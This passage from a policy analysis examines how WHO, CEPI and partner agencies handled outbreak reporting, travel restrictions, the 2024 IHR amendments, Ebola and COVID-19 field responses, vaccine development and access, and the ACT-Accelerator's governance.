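It also assumes that the government can keep the outbreak secret. Suppose instead there is a 60% chance that journalists, clinicians or a service such as ProMED will reveal it anyway, leading to the same restrictions. Reporting then adds only $160 million to the expected loss. If help that comes after exposure is worth nothing, the gain from reporting is still $200 million, so the government does better to report. If late help is worth as much as early help, the gain shrinks to $80 million, and the government again does better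 to stay silent. Reporting is the better choice as long as late help is worth less than a third of early help. Unofficial surveillance can therefore give governments a reason to report, as well as finding outbreaks sooner.

Real officials do not calculate this neatly. Much of the delay in Wuhan occurred below the national government, among people who may have feared blame from their superiors more than lost trade.

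The Emergency Committee tried to reduce the harm countries face for reporting outbreaks. It asked the world to see the January declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China" and praised the country's transparency. This may encourage the next government to report an outbreak, but China had been slow to share information, and the Trump administration accused Tedros of being too deferential to Beijing.

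### Travel restrictions and Article 43

Several governments ignored the advice against travel restrictions. On 31 January, the day after the declaration, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Gian Luca Burci, a professor of international law in Geneva, told FactCheck.org that as the pandemic grew, several states closed their borders completely or imposed mass lockdowns, neither of which WHO was recommending.

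Such measures do not automatically break Article 43, which lets a state go further than WHO recommends if no less restrictive measure would work. The state should rely on scientific evidence, but it may use whatever information is available when that evidence is insufficient. Evidence about a new virus is nearly always insufficient at first, so a government can usually argue that it has complied.

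A government must generally give WHO its reasons when it turns travellers or goods away or holds them for more than 24 hours. WHO can then ask the government to reconsider. The government must review the measure within three months, and a country harmed by it can ask for talks. When talks fail, the dispute can go to arbitration only if both states have accepted arbitration, and no one can order a border to reopen at any stage.

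By the time an outbreak is public, the affected state has already reported it, so closing a border cannot discourage that report. The closure may discourage another government from reporting a different outbreak years later, but the government that closes its border bears only a small part of that harm. Governments can therefore easily promise before an outbreak not to punish countries that report, but are tempted to break that promise once an outbreak begins.

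Strict enforcement would also have drawbacks, because a border closure can give a country time to prepare. The Independent Panel approved of countries that acted early to gain time, though it did not single out border closures. It also criticized the regulations for emphasizing what states should not do more than what they should do.

### The 2024 amendments and the US rejection

The United States began the revision of the regulations in January 2022 by proposing 13 amendments. Other states added their own, bringing the total to more than 300. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set, which took effect on 19 September 2025.

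The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC that arises from a communicable disease and meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely, to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
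- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. He follows the same procedure as for an ordinary PHEIC, and his recommendations are still only advice. WHO can now formally use the word "pandemic", which many governments seemed to be waiting for in February 2020. It is doubtful that WHO would have used it in time, since a committee that hesitated over a PHEIC on 23 January might have hesitated longer over a higher level of alert.

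The other changes are modest. WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines and other products during an emergency. Each state must name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. A new committee of all the states will oversee implementation, but it may only advise and assist. Article 43 changed little, apart from giving the Director-General a role in helping states to talk. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), the resolution that adopted the changes, asks the Director-General to develop a method of risk assessment for future declarations. The declaration on Ebola in May 2026 came under the amended rules.

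The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. In a joint statement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments expanded WHO's authority and threatened national sovereignty. They also said the amendments forced countries to adopt digital health documents and did too little about WHO's exposure to political influence, above all from China. The US Department of Health and Human Services and Kennedy went further in a press release and a video, claiming that WHO could now order lockdowns.

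The text of the amendments does not support the claims about lockdowns and digital documents, because WHO's recommendations remain non-binding and states may keep using paper certificates. Kennedy also faulted WHO for failing to enforce the older regulations against China. Gostin, who helped draft the amendments, replied that Kennedy "can't have it both ways". The complaint about China has more substance. WHO still cannot force a government to give it accurate or timely information, though rejecting the amendments does not give it that power.

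Ten other states also rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The new category of pandemic emergency therefore does not legally apply to every country. This may matter little in practice, since a pandemic emergency creates so few duties, but it gives a government that wants to ignore one another excuse to do so.

### One alarm or several

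In January 2020, the committee asked for an intermediate level below a PHEIC, but the amendments added a level above it. States had considered an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but rejected it.

The case for a lower alert level is that outbreaks differ in severity, but the committee can only answer yes or no. On 22 January its members might quickly have agreed on an alert advising governments to prepare, but instead the world heard that there was no emergency.

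But every additional level gives experts another threshold to argue over, and a government can treat a lower alert as permission to wait for a higher one. Many governments waited in February 2020 even though WHO had already issued its highest alert. Trading partners might also impose restrictions at the first alert, so reporting would hurt a state as much as before.

WHO can also give graded advice without a formal alert level. On 23 January, the committee declined to call the outbreak an emergency but told all countries to expect imported cases and prepare to find and isolate patients and trace their contacts. An intermediate alert would have given that advice a label and perhaps more attention. A week later, the committee repeated much of the same advice under the highest alert available, and most governments still did not act on it.

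## Running the field response

To stop an Ebola outbreak, responders must find each patient, trace the people that patient has touched and bury the dead safely. They work in villages and crowded clinics, and they need vehicles, protective clothing, regular pay and a manager who can make decisions. WHO supplied too little of this in West Africa in 2014 until the epidemic was out of control, and it rebuilt its emergency work because of that failure.

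### Five months in West Africa

Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. WHO's Executive Board asked for an inquiry, and Chan appointed six outside experts under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. In May 2015 they still could not say why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). They gave several reasons in their final report that July (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015).

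Experienced staff in Geneva and at the regional office for Africa had warned that the crisis was serious, some after working in the field. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had given the same warning. Senior leaders either never received the staff's warnings or missed their significance. They also hesitated to challenge governments, some of which at first denied having cases, and worried that declaring an emergency would do economic harm. Critics had attacked WHO for declaring one over H1N1 influenza in 2009, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had stayed small.

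WHO's structure made this worse. It has a headquarters, six regional offices and some 150 country offices, and the governments of each region elect their own regional director. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2012) had warned that this weakened the Director-General's authority and left the chain of command unclear. Several of Chan's predecessors had tried to bring power back to Geneva. The political scientist Hanrieder found that all of them failed and that the regions gradually gained more control over budgets and staff.

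In 2014 the Africa office had fewer than ten people working on outbreaks and emergencies for its whole region, because budget cuts between 2011 and 2013 had shrunk the team. Country offices with almost no money for the response told the panel that Geneva and the regional office answered them slowly or not at all.

All of these offices belonged to one agency, which already had the mandate to respond to outbreaks, but work still stalled when it passed from one office to another. Giving a job to a single organisation therefore does not guarantee that the offices within it will work together.

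A second gap lay between WHO and the agencies that handle wars and natural disasters. In such crises the UN groups relief organisations into clusters for health, logistics, food and other needs, each with a lead agency. WHO leads the health cluster, but nobody had settled when an outbreak becomes a humanitarian emergency. Some officials were reluctant to call in the clusters because they feared the response would be unwieldy. The head of one humanitarian agency told the panel that colleagues had paid little attention to Ebola at first "because to us the numbers were so small".

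More than 40 other governments imposed travel or trade measures that WHO had not recommended. These added to the difficulty because they also kept relief workers and supplies out of the affected countries.

### A new mission in the middle of an epidemic

On 19 September 2014 the UN Secretary-General set up a separate body, the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel credited the UN's leadership with raising money and persuading some countries to send troops. The mission did less well in the field, where it bypassed the clusters and took two months to establish itself at the height of the epidemic.

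UNMEER also displaced a smaller coordination centre that 11 countries in the region had asked for. The centre had been open for about two months and cost less to run because partner organisations had lent it staff. The panel advised the UN never to set up another mission like UNMEER for a health emergency. It thought the mission might have been unnecessary if WHO had brought in the humanitarian agencies that spring or summer.

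It remained unclear who was in charge even as more organisations joined the response. In Liberia the US military worked under civilian authority, while in Sierra Leone the British military at first did not. Many experts left before they had learned their jobs, and when the panel visited in 2015 some still did not know who they reported to. Health officials had also bluntly told the public that Ebola had no treatment, which gave sick people little reason to come forward.

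### The reform of 2016

The panel considered creating a new agency, giving the work to another UN agency, or rebuilding WHO. It estimated that a new agency would take one to two years and at least $100 million to set up, plus another $100 million a year in overheads. Either alternative to WHO would still have needed WHO's experts and its powers under the International Health Regulations, which would have added another hand-off. The panel therefore chose to rebuild WHO, even though it had concluded that WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture for the job.

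The WHO Health Emergencies Programme began work on 1 July 2016. Devex reported that the plan promised "one clear line of authority, one workforce, one budget". An executive director would oversee planning, money and staffing, and could reassign people in Geneva, the regions and the country offices. But regional directors might share some of these tasks, so the line of authority was already less clear than promised. The panel had proposed a clearer rule, under which regional emergency teams would answer to their regional director in normal times and directly to the head of emergencies in the most serious crises.

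WHO grades emergencies from 1 to 3 according to how much help they need. For a serious emergency, it sets up an incident management system, a temporary chain of command under a single manager. Health operations, information, logistics and finance report to that manager, so the manager does not have to negotiate with a separate department for each truck or contract. A contingency fund can pay for the first weeks, before donors respond.

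States also created the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee (IOAC), whose outside members visit field operations and review the programme. According to WHO, the committee has reported to the World Health Assembly through the Director-General since 2018, so its reports pass through the office it assesses. Much of the evidence about the programme comes from this committee, which has often been critical but was set up to help the reform succeed.

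### Ebola in eastern Congo

Two Ebola outbreaks began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The one in Equateur province ended in under three months, after 54 cases. The other, in the eastern provinces of North Kivu and Ituri, lasted almost two years. By 12 April 2020 it had infected 3,456 people and killed 2,266, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations' health arm runs short of $83 million*.

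The oversight committee visited Congo in the spring of 2019. In *From "never again" to the "new normal"* (Harvey, Ammar and colleagues, 2019), its report for the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, the committee judged the first weeks in the east the fastest, best equipped and best funded start to any Ebola response. After that, responders could not reach enough of the people at risk. Armed groups attacked communities and health teams, and the teams had to stop work for a time after attacks in September and October 2018. By mid-2019, violence had killed seven health workers.

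Many residents also distrusted the response. Foreigners and officials who had neglected the region for decades suddenly arrived with money for a single disease. In December 2018 the government postponed elections there, citing Ebola, although public health advice did not support the delay and no WHO incident manager could have reversed it. Some people concluded that the epidemic was a political tool.

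As late as February 2019, WHO and the health ministry admitted that they were poorly monitoring what communities thought of their work. In 2021 the committee also criticised WHO for its slow inquiry into allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse during the response, as Devex's *WHO's investigation into DRC misconduct is too slow, committee finds* reported.

The gap between health and humanitarian agencies also reappeared, even though eastern Congo was already in a humanitarian crisis. The wider UN system took almost 12 months to adopt practices that had worked in West Africa. Money was part of the problem, since donors had covered only about a quarter of that year's $1.65 billion humanitarian appeal for Congo. But Harvey and colleagues also found no clear rules for when other agencies should join or when the UN should appoint an overall leader. They proposed that responders agree at the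 start of each outbreak on indicators and thresholds that would trigger set steps, such as bringing in relief agencies or naming a leader from a list of vetted coordinators.

This hand-off had also failed in 2014, and several panels had examined it since then. Violence and mistrust would probably have prolonged the epidemic under any arrangement, but the division of labour can fairly be blamed for the months spent waiting for other agencies.

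### COVID-19

WHO activated its incident management system on 1 January 2020, one day after it learned of the cases in Wuhan. On 4 February the UN activated its crisis management team, which WHO led for the first time. The UN later set up a task force to increase supplies of protective equipment, ventilators and laboratory materials. Such a task force can coordinate orders and transport but can't make governments share scarce supplies.

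The people running the incident management system were soon overstretched. In May 2020 the programme was handling 60 graded crises, five at the highest grade. IOAC's *Interim report on WHO's response to COVID-19* (2020) also described how written guidance on testing, masks and shortages of protective equipment lagged behind what WHO officials told the press. Health ministries sometimes heard about a new policy before they had instructions for carrying it out.

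The programme's core budget was small for a pandemic. WHO had allotted it $554 million for 2018 and 2019 and raised 82% of that, or about $227 million a year. WHO estimated that it needed $1.7 billion for the pandemic through the end of 2020, and in May it was $1.3 billion short.

The IOAC found that WHO's dependence on earmarked donations had hampered planning and staff management. A manager whose grant ends next year can't safely offer a five-year contract.

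The committee found that WHO had responded faster to COVID-19 than to SARS or MERS, another coronavirus disease, but many governments had not. Governments sent data of varying quality, which made it hard to compare outbreaks across countries. More than 100 governments told WHO they had gone beyond its travel advice, and WHO could not penalise any of them.

### Command inside WHO, authority outside it

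Felicity Harvey, who chaired the committee, told states in 2020 that the programme's work showed "a high degree of operational success". Devex reported that the programme was managing up to 500 health events a year. The strongest support for her view is that WHO got faster at starting a response. In 2014 it took months to mobilise, in 2018 it had the basics in place within days, and in 2020 it activated its command system overnight.

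The comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect. Congo had dealt with nine Ebola outbreaks before the one in North Kivu and Ituri, while Guinea had no such experience, and by 2018 responders had a vaccine. Activating a command system is also much easier than ending an epidemic. Still, the response started faster for two very different diseases, which is good evidence that centralizing command inside WHO helped.

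Critics can reply that states gave WHO more tasks without the authority to carry them out. WHO still needs governments to admit its teams and share their data. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that WHO asked governments 255 times in 2025 to verify possible health threats and got an answer within 24 hours in only 61% of cases. Relief agencies have their own boards and donors, and an incident manager cannot order them to deploy.

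The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had raised the possibility of mandatory action when a fragile state has neither the capacity nor the will to stop a dangerous outbreak. States have never given WHO the power to impose such action, and it probably would not have solved the problem in eastern Congo. Many people there already distrusted the response because they associated it with the government and outsiders, and teams imposed on the country might have met even more resistance.

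Authority over partners looks more achievable. UN agencies could agree in advance when each joins a response and who then leads it, without a new treaty or any state giving up control of its territory. Such an agreement would have addressed a failure that occurred in both West Africa and Congo.

### Cuts and the return of the regions

Emergency command inside WHO has since become less centralized. In its 2026 report, the oversight committee warned that WHO was moving away from the single line of command, according to Ramakrishnan, who follows WHO for the advocacy group Third World Network. The Director-General had delegated a growing number of decisions about emergency operations, including staff and budgets, to regional directors. States had intended the programme's head to rank as a Deputy Director-General and to be hired by open competition. The Director-General now appoints the head directly,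 at one rank lower, and the head no longer has a permanent seat in the group where the Director-General meets the regional directors.

WHO has reasons to delegate. It responded to 50 emergencies in 82 countries in 2025, and its Geneva headquarters can't sensibly make every decision about them. Regional directors know the governments they deal with. But the 2016 reform was meant to unite the powers these directors are gaining, and an epidemic that crosses from one region into another would again need several offices to agree.

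Funding has also fallen. Donors met only 58% of the programme's 2025 appeal, and the programme lost 23% of its workforce. In December 2024, WHO had dedicated, trained coordinators for about 24 of 28 active health clusters. A year later, it had them for 18 of 24. More than two fifths of those coordinators were temporary staff or consultants, and WHO expected that half of all coordinators might lose their posts in 2026. Despite the cuts, WHO can now track its emergency supplies from purchase to delivery, including their expiry dates. The programme had to respond to Ebola's return to Congo in 2026 with fewer staff and less money.

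WHO and its partners also want countries to rely less on experts flown in from abroad. In May 2026 they launched a strategy for the Global Health Emergency Corps that aims to give every country a workforce ready for emergencies by 2030. Ethiopia, Germany and Brazil hosted the launch, with support from the Gates Foundation and the Institute of Philanthropy, according to WHO EMRO's *Building an emergency-ready health workforce by 2030* (2026).

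Local staff can start work before any foreign team has permission to enter, and they are more likely to speak the language and know whom people trust. But somebody has to pay them between emergencies, which is hard for the poorest countries and unappealing to donors who are cutting their budgets. They also work for their own governments, so WHO can ask for their help in a neighbouring country but cannot order them to go. The same is already true of the experts it borrows through GOARN.

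## Developing vaccines and treatments

A vaccine lets a response team protect the people around each patient, rather than only isolate patients and trace their contacts. WHO and CEPI divide the work of getting such products ready. WHO's R&D Blueprint, set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, names the pathogens that most need research. For these it draws up roadmaps of what scientists still have to learn, as The Indian Practitioner's *WHO to identify pathogens that could cause future outbreaks and pandemics* explains. It may also write a target product profile, which specifies for developers what a vaccine or drug has to do. WHO also helps design trials but pays for little of the development. CEPI pays companies and universities to develop the products, accepts that many candidates will fail, and sets conditions on who gets the products and at what price.

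When CEPI was new, WHO wanted to keep setting scientific priorities and coordinating with regulators, and Gavi wanted to keep purchasing vaccines, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023). CEPI took on the work nobody else was doing, developing vaccines for diseases with little commercial market. By December 2019 it had committed up to $706 million to support 19 vaccine candidates against its priority pathogens, according to *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020), an account by CEPI's own leadership.

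### From priority list to stockpile

Lassa fever, a haemorrhagic disease that people in West Africa catch mainly from rats, shows how often a vaccine has to change hands:

1. WHO to funders. The Blueprint put Lassa on its 2018 priority list. WHO (2022) later set that list beside those of CEPI, Australia, Britain and the US National Institutes of Health, and Lassa was on all five. No funder has to follow WHO's list, so this agreement was partly luck.
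2. CEPI to developers. CEPI chooses candidates, and its contracts release money as each one passes agreed tests.
3. Developers to trial sites. Hospitals in affected countries must recruit volunteers and recognise cases. IAVI, a non-profit research organisation, began a mid-stage trial of its CEPI-funded Lassa vaccine in West Africa in 2024.
4. Developers to regulators. National authorities license the vaccine. WHO then reviews its quality so that UN agencies can buy it, or lists it temporarily in an emergency.
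5. CEPI to Gavi. CEPI may have negotiated a right to the first doses, but somebody else has to pay for them. Gavi's board must decide that the vaccine deserves its money, and UNICEF must sign a contract with the manufacturer.
6. Stockpile to outbreak. For existing stockpiles, WHO, UNICEF, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and the Red Cross federation decide together which requests to grant.

No Lassa vaccine has been licensed yet, but an Ebola vaccine has been licensed and stockpiled. A trial in Guinea showed strong protection in July 2015. In January 2016 Gavi paid the manufacturer, Merck, $5 million in advance to keep 300,000 doses ready and apply for a licence. European regulators approved the vaccine in November 2019, and the stockpile opened in January 2021, five and a half years after the first results. The delay did less harm than it might have, because Congo's authorities let responders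 use the unlicensed vaccine from 2018 under a research protocol. The vaccine protects against only one species of Ebola virus, not the Bundibugyo species that caused the 2026 epidemic.

### CEPI's early bets on COVID-19

CEPI started its first three COVID-19 vaccine programmes on 23 January 2020, 12 days after the Fudan team released the virus's genome, when the world had 581 confirmed cases. The same day, WHO's Emergency Committee declined for the second time to advise declaring an international emergency, but CEPI didn't need a declaration to start work.

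The first trial of a CEPI-supported vaccine began on 16 March, 65 days after the genome's release. An early CEPI briefing to Gavi listed nine candidates. The table gives the dates of CEPI's announcements or contracts and what became of each candidate.

| Developer | CEPI's COVID-19 support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 23 January 2020 | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Inovio | 23 January 2020 | No authorisation |
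| University of Queensland and CSL | 23 January 2020 | Abandoned in December 2020 because it caused false positive HIV tests |
| CureVac | 29 January 2020 | About 48% efficacy; withdrawn in October 2021 |
| University of Hong Kong | 18 March 2020 | Emergency use in China from December 2022, as a nasal spray |
| Institut Pasteur, with Themis and Merck | 19 March 2020 | Abandoned in January 2021 after a weak immune response |
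| Novavax | 20 March 2020 | On WHO's emergency list in December 2021 |
| Clover | 9 April 2020 | Emergency use in China from December 2022 |
| Oxford and AstraZeneca | 4 June 2020, for manufacturing | UK authorisation in December 2020 |

Three of the nine vaccine candidates CEPI funded were on WHO's emergency list by the end of 2021, a good result for a portfolio assembled before anyone knew whether a coronavirus vaccine would work. Earlier CEPI grants for a MERS vaccine also contributed to Oxford's success, because the team adapted the same technology to the new virus.

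CEPI also paid for production before trials had shown which vaccines worked. In June 2020 it ordered 100 million glass vials, enough to hold two billion doses at 20 per vial. It later made an interest-free loan to Dynavax, which makes an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to a vaccine. Dynavax would repay the loan only from sales. A commercial lender would be unlikely to offer such terms, but without them a manufacturer might wait for trial results and lose months.

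Governments with more money than CEPI were also funding vaccines that had not yet been proven to work. Usher reported in *The Lancet* that by early 2021 donors had given CEPI $1.4 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, and it had made grants to ten developers. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, committed more than $10 billion to six candidates, though much of that was for buying doses. CEPI gave Novavax up to $399 million, and the United States promised it $1.6 billion. CEPI gave Moderna just under $1 million, compared with about $2.5 billion from the US government by August 2020. By March 2021 US contracts covered more than a billion doses, all for people in the United States.

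### The dispute over access conditions

CEPI had already loosened its access policy by the time it signed these contracts. Its board had approved the original in February 2017, with help from MSF, which then had a seat on the interim board. MSF (2019) describes the original as making clear commitments on affordable prices, transparency and patent management. It required CEPI to publish a summary of each agreement's main terms unless the board approved an exception for an exceptional reason. Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* reported that a draft in October 2018 dropped the need for board approval. In December the board adopted a shorter policy with far less detail.

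In an open letter in March 2019, MSF called CEPI's policy change "an alarming step backwards" and blamed pressure from industry, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. CEPI replied that its commitment to access had not changed, and that the earlier policy had been too prescriptive and had put off potential partners (KFF's *MSF, CEPI Exchange Comments Regarding Access To CEPI-Supported Vaccines*). CEPI's board stood by the revision, and MSF said its concerns had deepened.

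CEPI's reply is partly persuasive, because a company can refuse a grant, and a strict policy that no company accepts would give poor countries nothing. But the same argument could justify dropping almost any condition, and outsiders cannot test it if the contracts stay secret. In 2023, activist groups were still asking CEPI to publish its pricing terms (Green, 2023, *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*).

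COVID-19 tested the revised policy. CEPI wrote its contracts with developers in two stages. Step 1 contracts provided money quickly and left most access terms for later. Step 2 contracts provided much larger sums and set stronger conditions. Developers had to offer doses from CEPI-funded production first to COVAX, the pooled purchasing scheme. If a developer broke its promises, CEPI could hand the project to another company under what it called a public health licence.

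Moderna signed only a Step 1 contract. It accepted CEPI's access policy in general terms and agreed to negotiate an access plan in good faith if a larger deal followed, but none did. According to *Letter to CEPI*, by the US consumer group Public Citizen, Moderna then set its own prices and put rich countries' orders first. Public Citizen argues that CEPI could have asked for more in return for early money. However, CEPI had very little leverage, because its grant was under $1 million and Moderna would soon receive billions from the US government. Moderna might have refused the grant if the terms had been stricter.

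Other contracts did more. In one, AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine at no profit during the pandemic and let CEPI audit its calculation. By November 2021 the company and its partners had supplied about two billion doses, roughly two thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries. Halabi and colleagues consider this CEPI's most visible success apart from its leading part in setting up COVAX. But only about 175 million of the doses, fewer than one in ten, had gone through COVAX, and India's own vaccination campaign used much of the rest. Oxford University had also insisted on the no-profit price, so it is hard to tell how much CEPI's conditions contributed.

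The fullest evidence comes from a review of 28 agreements, which CEPI (2022) commissioned from the Georgetown University researchers who also wrote the Halabi article. They found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. When they wrote, only one vaccine under a Step 2 contract had reached WHO's emergency list. The strongest conditions therefore applied mostly to vaccines that arrived late or not at all.

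CEPI's staff and access committee disagreed about whether this was avoidable. Some thought the world needed any promising vaccine, so CEPI was right to pay first and bargain later. Others thought it could have obtained modest concessions even at Step 1. The nine interviewees were all from CEPI, so the companies were not asked what terms they would have accepted.

The review also recommended that CEPI stay involved in negotiating prices. In several contracts, CEPI had set only the pricing method, production cost plus a percentage, and left Gavi to negotiate the price itself. This division could weaken a promise of access, because the funder has the most leverage before it pays and the buyer negotiates only afterwards. A single agency could have negotiated funding and price together, but it would still have been competing with the US government.

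### Treatments and tests without a funder of their own

CEPI paid for vaccines, but no body with a similar budget paid for drugs and diagnostic tests. In April 2020 health agencies formed the ACT-Accelerator, a temporary partnership to develop and share all three. Unitaid, which funds new health products for poor countries, led its work on treatments with Wellcome. FIND, a non-profit developer of tests, led the work on diagnostics with the Global Fund, which mainly fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. None of these four bodies had spent the previous three years building a portfolio for epidemics, as CEPI had.

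Doctors still needed to know which existing drugs worked against Covid-19. Two large trials, WHO's Solidarity and Oxford University's RECOVERY in Britain, began testing them in March 2020. Both trials randomly assigned hospital patients to a drug or to usual care and compared how many died. They required little paperwork so that crowded hospitals could take part.

RECOVERY enrolled its first patient on 19 March and announced its most important result on 16 June, 89 days later. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, cut deaths within 28 days among patients on ventilators from 41.4% to 29.3%, saving about one life for every eight treated. Deaths among patients receiving oxygen without a ventilator fell from 26.2% to 23.3%, and patients who needed neither did not benefit. By the end of June the trial had also shown that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and lopinavir–ritonavir,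 an HIV treatment, did not reduce deaths.

Solidarity published its first results on 15 October, about seven months after it began. It had enrolled 11,330 patients in 405 hospitals in 30 countries. None of the four treatments it tested (hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir, interferon and the antiviral remdesivir) had a clear effect on overall deaths. A week before the results came out, the European Commission had signed a contract for up to 500,000 courses of remdesivir, a purchase it might have changed if the results had come in August.

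RECOVERY was faster partly because it ran in one country. Britain's health service could open the same trial in most of its hospitals under a single set of approvals. For Solidarity, WHO had to persuade each government to take part, and each country's regulators and ethics committees made their own decisions. Comparing the trials by speed alone is a little unfair, because a large benefit shows up sooner than the absence of one, and RECOVERY happened to test a drug that worked. But RECOVERY also enrolled patients faster. Its dexamethasone comparison alone included more than 6,400 patients in three months, over half as many as Solidarity enrolled for all its treatments in seven months.

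Merging WHO, CEPI and Gavi would not have removed the need for 30 national approvals. A standing funder for treatments could have helped by paying hospitals to keep a trial network ready between epidemics, with protocols that regulators had already reviewed. Nobody had that job in 2020, and the agencies tried to fill the gap during the emergency. The weakness of treatment research can therefore be blamed partly on how the functions were divided.

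### The 100 Days Mission

On 2 December 2020, Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, 326 days after the release of the virus's genome. CEPI now wants to cut this to 100 days. G7 leaders backed the target in 2021, and CEPI made it the centre of its strategy for 2022–2026.

*From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026), an interview with CEPI's strategy director, explains that CEPI's vaccine timeline starts only when scientists have detected and characterised the threat. The timeline therefore excludes the 15 days between Zhang Jixian's report in Wuhan and the release of the genome. The goal is a vaccine ready to start deployment, so the timeline also excludes most of the time needed to make and distribute billions of doses.

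Even this shorter stretch would require testing vaccines differently. In 2020 the first human trial of a CEPI-supported vaccine began on day 65, which would leave 35 of the 100 days for everything else. The large trials then could not produce results until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. To finish in 100 days, developers would need a design prepared in advance, and regulators would need to allow the vaccine's use based on early safety data and immune responses. That is plausible when scientists already understand a closely related virus. For an unfamiliar virus, regulators would be approving a vaccine for healthy people with much less evidence that it protects them, and a mistake could damage trust in other vaccines too.

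This is one reason WHO, with strong support from CEPI, now backs research on whole families of viruses. In WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 28 virus families and one group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens. A vaccine for one member of a family may give developers a head start on a relative that nobody has listed, as the MERS work did for Oxford.

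The old list had one advantage, which was that funders could see what to buy because it named only a few diseases. Research on families spreads attention over many more viruses, most of which will never cause an epidemic. WHO has also handed some of the coordination to its Collaborative Open Research Consortia, each a network of institutes built around one family of pathogens. WHO calls this a shift from a centralised to a decentralised model. Specialists probably know their own viruses better than a committee in Geneva does, but someone still has to decide which families to fund when money is short.

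CEPI is already short of money. It asked donors for $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 strategy and raised just over $1.5 billion at its pledging summit in March 2022, according to Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*. Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, expected more pledges later. In May 2026, the European Union promised €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million for the 2027–2031 strategy (CEPI, 2026). Spread over five years, the European pledge comes to less than €15 million a year, while CEPI provided up to $399 million for a single vaccine candidate during the pandemic.

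The new strategy also widens CEPI's mission to developing "vaccines and other biologic countermeasures" (CEPI, 2026). Biologics are medicines made with living cells or organisms, such as antibodies given to patients or to people at risk of infection. Developing them would fill some of the gap in treatments, but CEPI would have to pay for this from a budget that already fell short for vaccines alone. Diagnostic tests and ordinary chemical drugs, including cheap ones such as dexamethasone, would remain outside its mission.

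## Buying and sharing vaccines during COVID-19

The first doses of a new vaccine usually go to whoever ordered them first. Poor countries got vaccines for the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic only after it was over, according to WHO's *ACT now, ACT together*. The agencies that formed the ACT-Accelerator in April 2020 wanted to avoid a repeat. COVAX, its vaccine arm, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little under half of them.

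### A partnership without a budget

WHO, the presidents of France and the European Commission, and the Gates Foundation launched the ACT-Accelerator on 24 April 2020. *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (Moon, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) pieced together its structure from public documents. The partnership had four pillars. CEPI and Gavi led the one for vaccines, and two others covered treatments and tests. The fourth, under the World Bank and the Global Fund, was meant to help health systems use all three products. WHO had a role in every pillar.

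The ACT-Accelerator had no legal personality and no bank account. In June 2020 it asked donors for $31 billion, but each donor had to give its money to one of the member agencies, whose board was then accountable for it. A Facilitation Council, chaired by Norway and South Africa, first met in September. Its members included 27 governments, but it could only advise, raise money and lobby. The agency heads discussed strategy in a separate group, and an office at WHO coordinated the work.

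No one was in charge of the whole budget, so donors in effect set the priorities. By mid-2021 they had almost fully funded that year's work on vaccines, but had given only 10% of what the partners wanted for tests and 8% of what they wanted for health systems.

Each agency was accountable to its own board, and its donors could cut off future grants. Governments waiting for vaccines had no comparable way to hold the agencies to account. Moon and colleagues also point out that some members supervised work for which they were themselves being supervised. The Gates Foundation funded every lead agency except Wellcome, had seats on the boards of Gavi, the Global Fund and Unitaid, and belonged to both the Council and the group of agency heads.

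Poorer governments had little say at first. The group meant to oversee the partnership in May 2020 consisted of nine high-income countries, WHO, two foundations and one international non-governmental organisation. Governments of low- and middle-income countries first had seats four months later, on the Facilitation Council. COVAX's designers barely involved regional bodies such as the African Union, and hesitated to include civil society groups for fear of delay. Those groups wrote to the ACT-Accelerator's leaders in February 2021 to ask for a meaningful role, and in June they got a place among the agency heads.

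Moon and colleagues, who all sat on a WHO-led working group on the partnership's ethics and governance, wanted clearer roles and a common policy on publishing information. They didn't favour merging the agencies in the short or medium term, although a single organisation would have been easier to hold accountable. They also didn't claim that better governance would have stopped rich countries from buying up vaccines.

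### The reviews of 2021 and 2022

The ACT-Accelerator published its first strategic review, by the consulting firm Dalberg, in October 2021. Devex's *A review says ACT-A should continue. Experts say changes are needed* reports that the review recommended continuing into 2022 as long as poorer countries critically needed the help. It also reports that Bruce Aylward, who ran the coordinating office at WHO, told reporters that rebalancing the seats on the Facilitation Council would be one way to address criticism.

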